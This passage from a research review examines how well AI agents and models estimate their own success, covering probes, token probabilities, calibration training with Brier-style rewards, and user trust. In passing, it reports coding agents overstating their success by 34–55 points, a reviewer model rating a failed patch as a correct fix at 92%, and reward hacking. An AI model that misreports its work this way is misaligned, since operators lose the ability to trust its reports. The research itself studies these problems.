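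Across the nine combinations of model and task, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A score based on average token probabilities ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, even after calibration. In one case, this score had an almost perfect calibration error of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A method that tracked how token probabilities changed over the run did better, at 0.58–0.80, so some of the probe's advantage doesn't require access to activations.

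The researchers tested each probe only on the kind of task it was trained on. A probe that works for database queries might not work for other tasks, and a developer would need labelled runs from each new setting to find out.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared other ways to score a finished run. They used five models and four sets of tasks, three of which simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Some scores combined the token probabilities of the agent's actions. Others came from asking the model to judge its own run, or from repeating the task three times and measuring how well the runs agreed.

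| Method | Extra work | Average AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | One more reading of the run | 0.691 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement between actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes, as judged by another model | Three more runs and three judgements | 0.686 |

These averages favour methods with many versions, because they use whichever version did best for each model and set of tasks. An operator would have to choose a version in advance. The choice made a large difference for token probabilities. With one model on the telephone tasks, averaging over all the agent's turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23, which means that failed runs usually had higher scores than successful ones.

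No method worked for every model and set of tasks. When models gave the probability that their own run had succeeded, the AUROC was 0.75–0.85 on one set of tasks but 0.23–0.66 on the airline tasks, of which there were only 50. When agreement between the outcomes of repeated runs was used instead, the AUROC was 0.87 for one model on the airline tasks but 0.34 for another on the telephone tasks. The second model succeeded 11% of the time, so its runs often agreed because they had all failed. Repeated runs can expose random mistakes, but an agent that misreads a company's refund policy may misread it the same way every time.

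Repeating a run also requires a safe copy of the environment, since an agent can't book the same customer's flight four times to compare the results. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only completed runs, so their results apply to deciding whether to accept finished work, not whether to stop an agent before it does harm.

### Training models to state calibrated probabilities

Ordinary training on right and wrong answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake loses no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by having the model state a confidence q with each answer and giving it the reward

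reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared penalty behind the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule.

| | States 90% | States 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Answer is wrong | −0.81 | −0.01 |

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p as its confidence. That expected reward is p², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. A logarithmic penalty would bring back a version of this problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

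The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. Then they tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: right answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
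| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other questions: right answers | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other questions: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other questions: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Unlike rescaling, this training made the stated number better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Just asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped far less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the trained model's calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the ordinary model's answers separated right from wrong slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. These averages were badly calibrated, but rescaling could correct this.

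These were questions with a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the idea to agents by having a model state its confidence at every step and scoring each statement against the outcome of the whole run. In the main test, which used a small model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, four versions of the reward reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

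Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of the agent's steps belonged to successful runs, and training lowered its average stated confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Stating 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

Training also made the agents better at ranking, raising the AUROC in the first three steps of a run from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then measured separately how well the agents told easy tasks from hard ones and how well they told good attempts from bad attempts at the same task. Training improved the first but did not detectably improve the second. An operator could therefore use the trained agent's estimate to give hard tasks to a person, but not to notice that a routine task was going wrong. The plot of the AI Clinician's values had a similar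 limitation, since it mostly compared patients, not doses.

In a second text-based game, training did make good and bad attempts easier to tell apart early on, but the benefit disappeared over the full run. *UCPO*, a paper on training language models, attributes both reward hacking and overconfidence to flaws in how existing methods use rewards for expressing uncertainty.

### How users read the model's confidence

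*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an MIT EECS article on work by Damani and colleagues, argues that stating 95% confidence while being right only half the time does more harm than an ordinary mistake, because nothing prompts users to check the answer elsewhere. The coding agents had a similar gap, overstating their success by 34 to 55 points in estimates made after the work.

Users also judge a model's confidence from its prose. In 2025 experiments by Steyvers and co-authors, people who read a language model's usual explanations generally overestimated how often its answers were right. When the researchers changed the wording to match the probability the model internally assigned to its answer, people judged its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

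That remedy requires an informative internal probability. The probability was informative for the factual questions in those experiments, but token probabilities were much less reliable for judging whether an agent's whole run had succeeded. Rewording a coding agent's report to match a poor estimate would make the report more cautious or more confident in the wrong places.

Those experiments also asked people to judge answers rather than approve an agent's work. An operator reviewing a patch sees the percentage alongside a fluent argument for accepting it. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a reviewer called a failed patch "a correct and complete fix" and gave it 92%. Even the bug-hunting reviewer gave that patch 85% and dismissed its own concerns as minor. A specific objection, like the one about the missing book identifier, at least gives the operator something to check in the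 code. The researchers did not test whether seeing such objections improves people's decisions.
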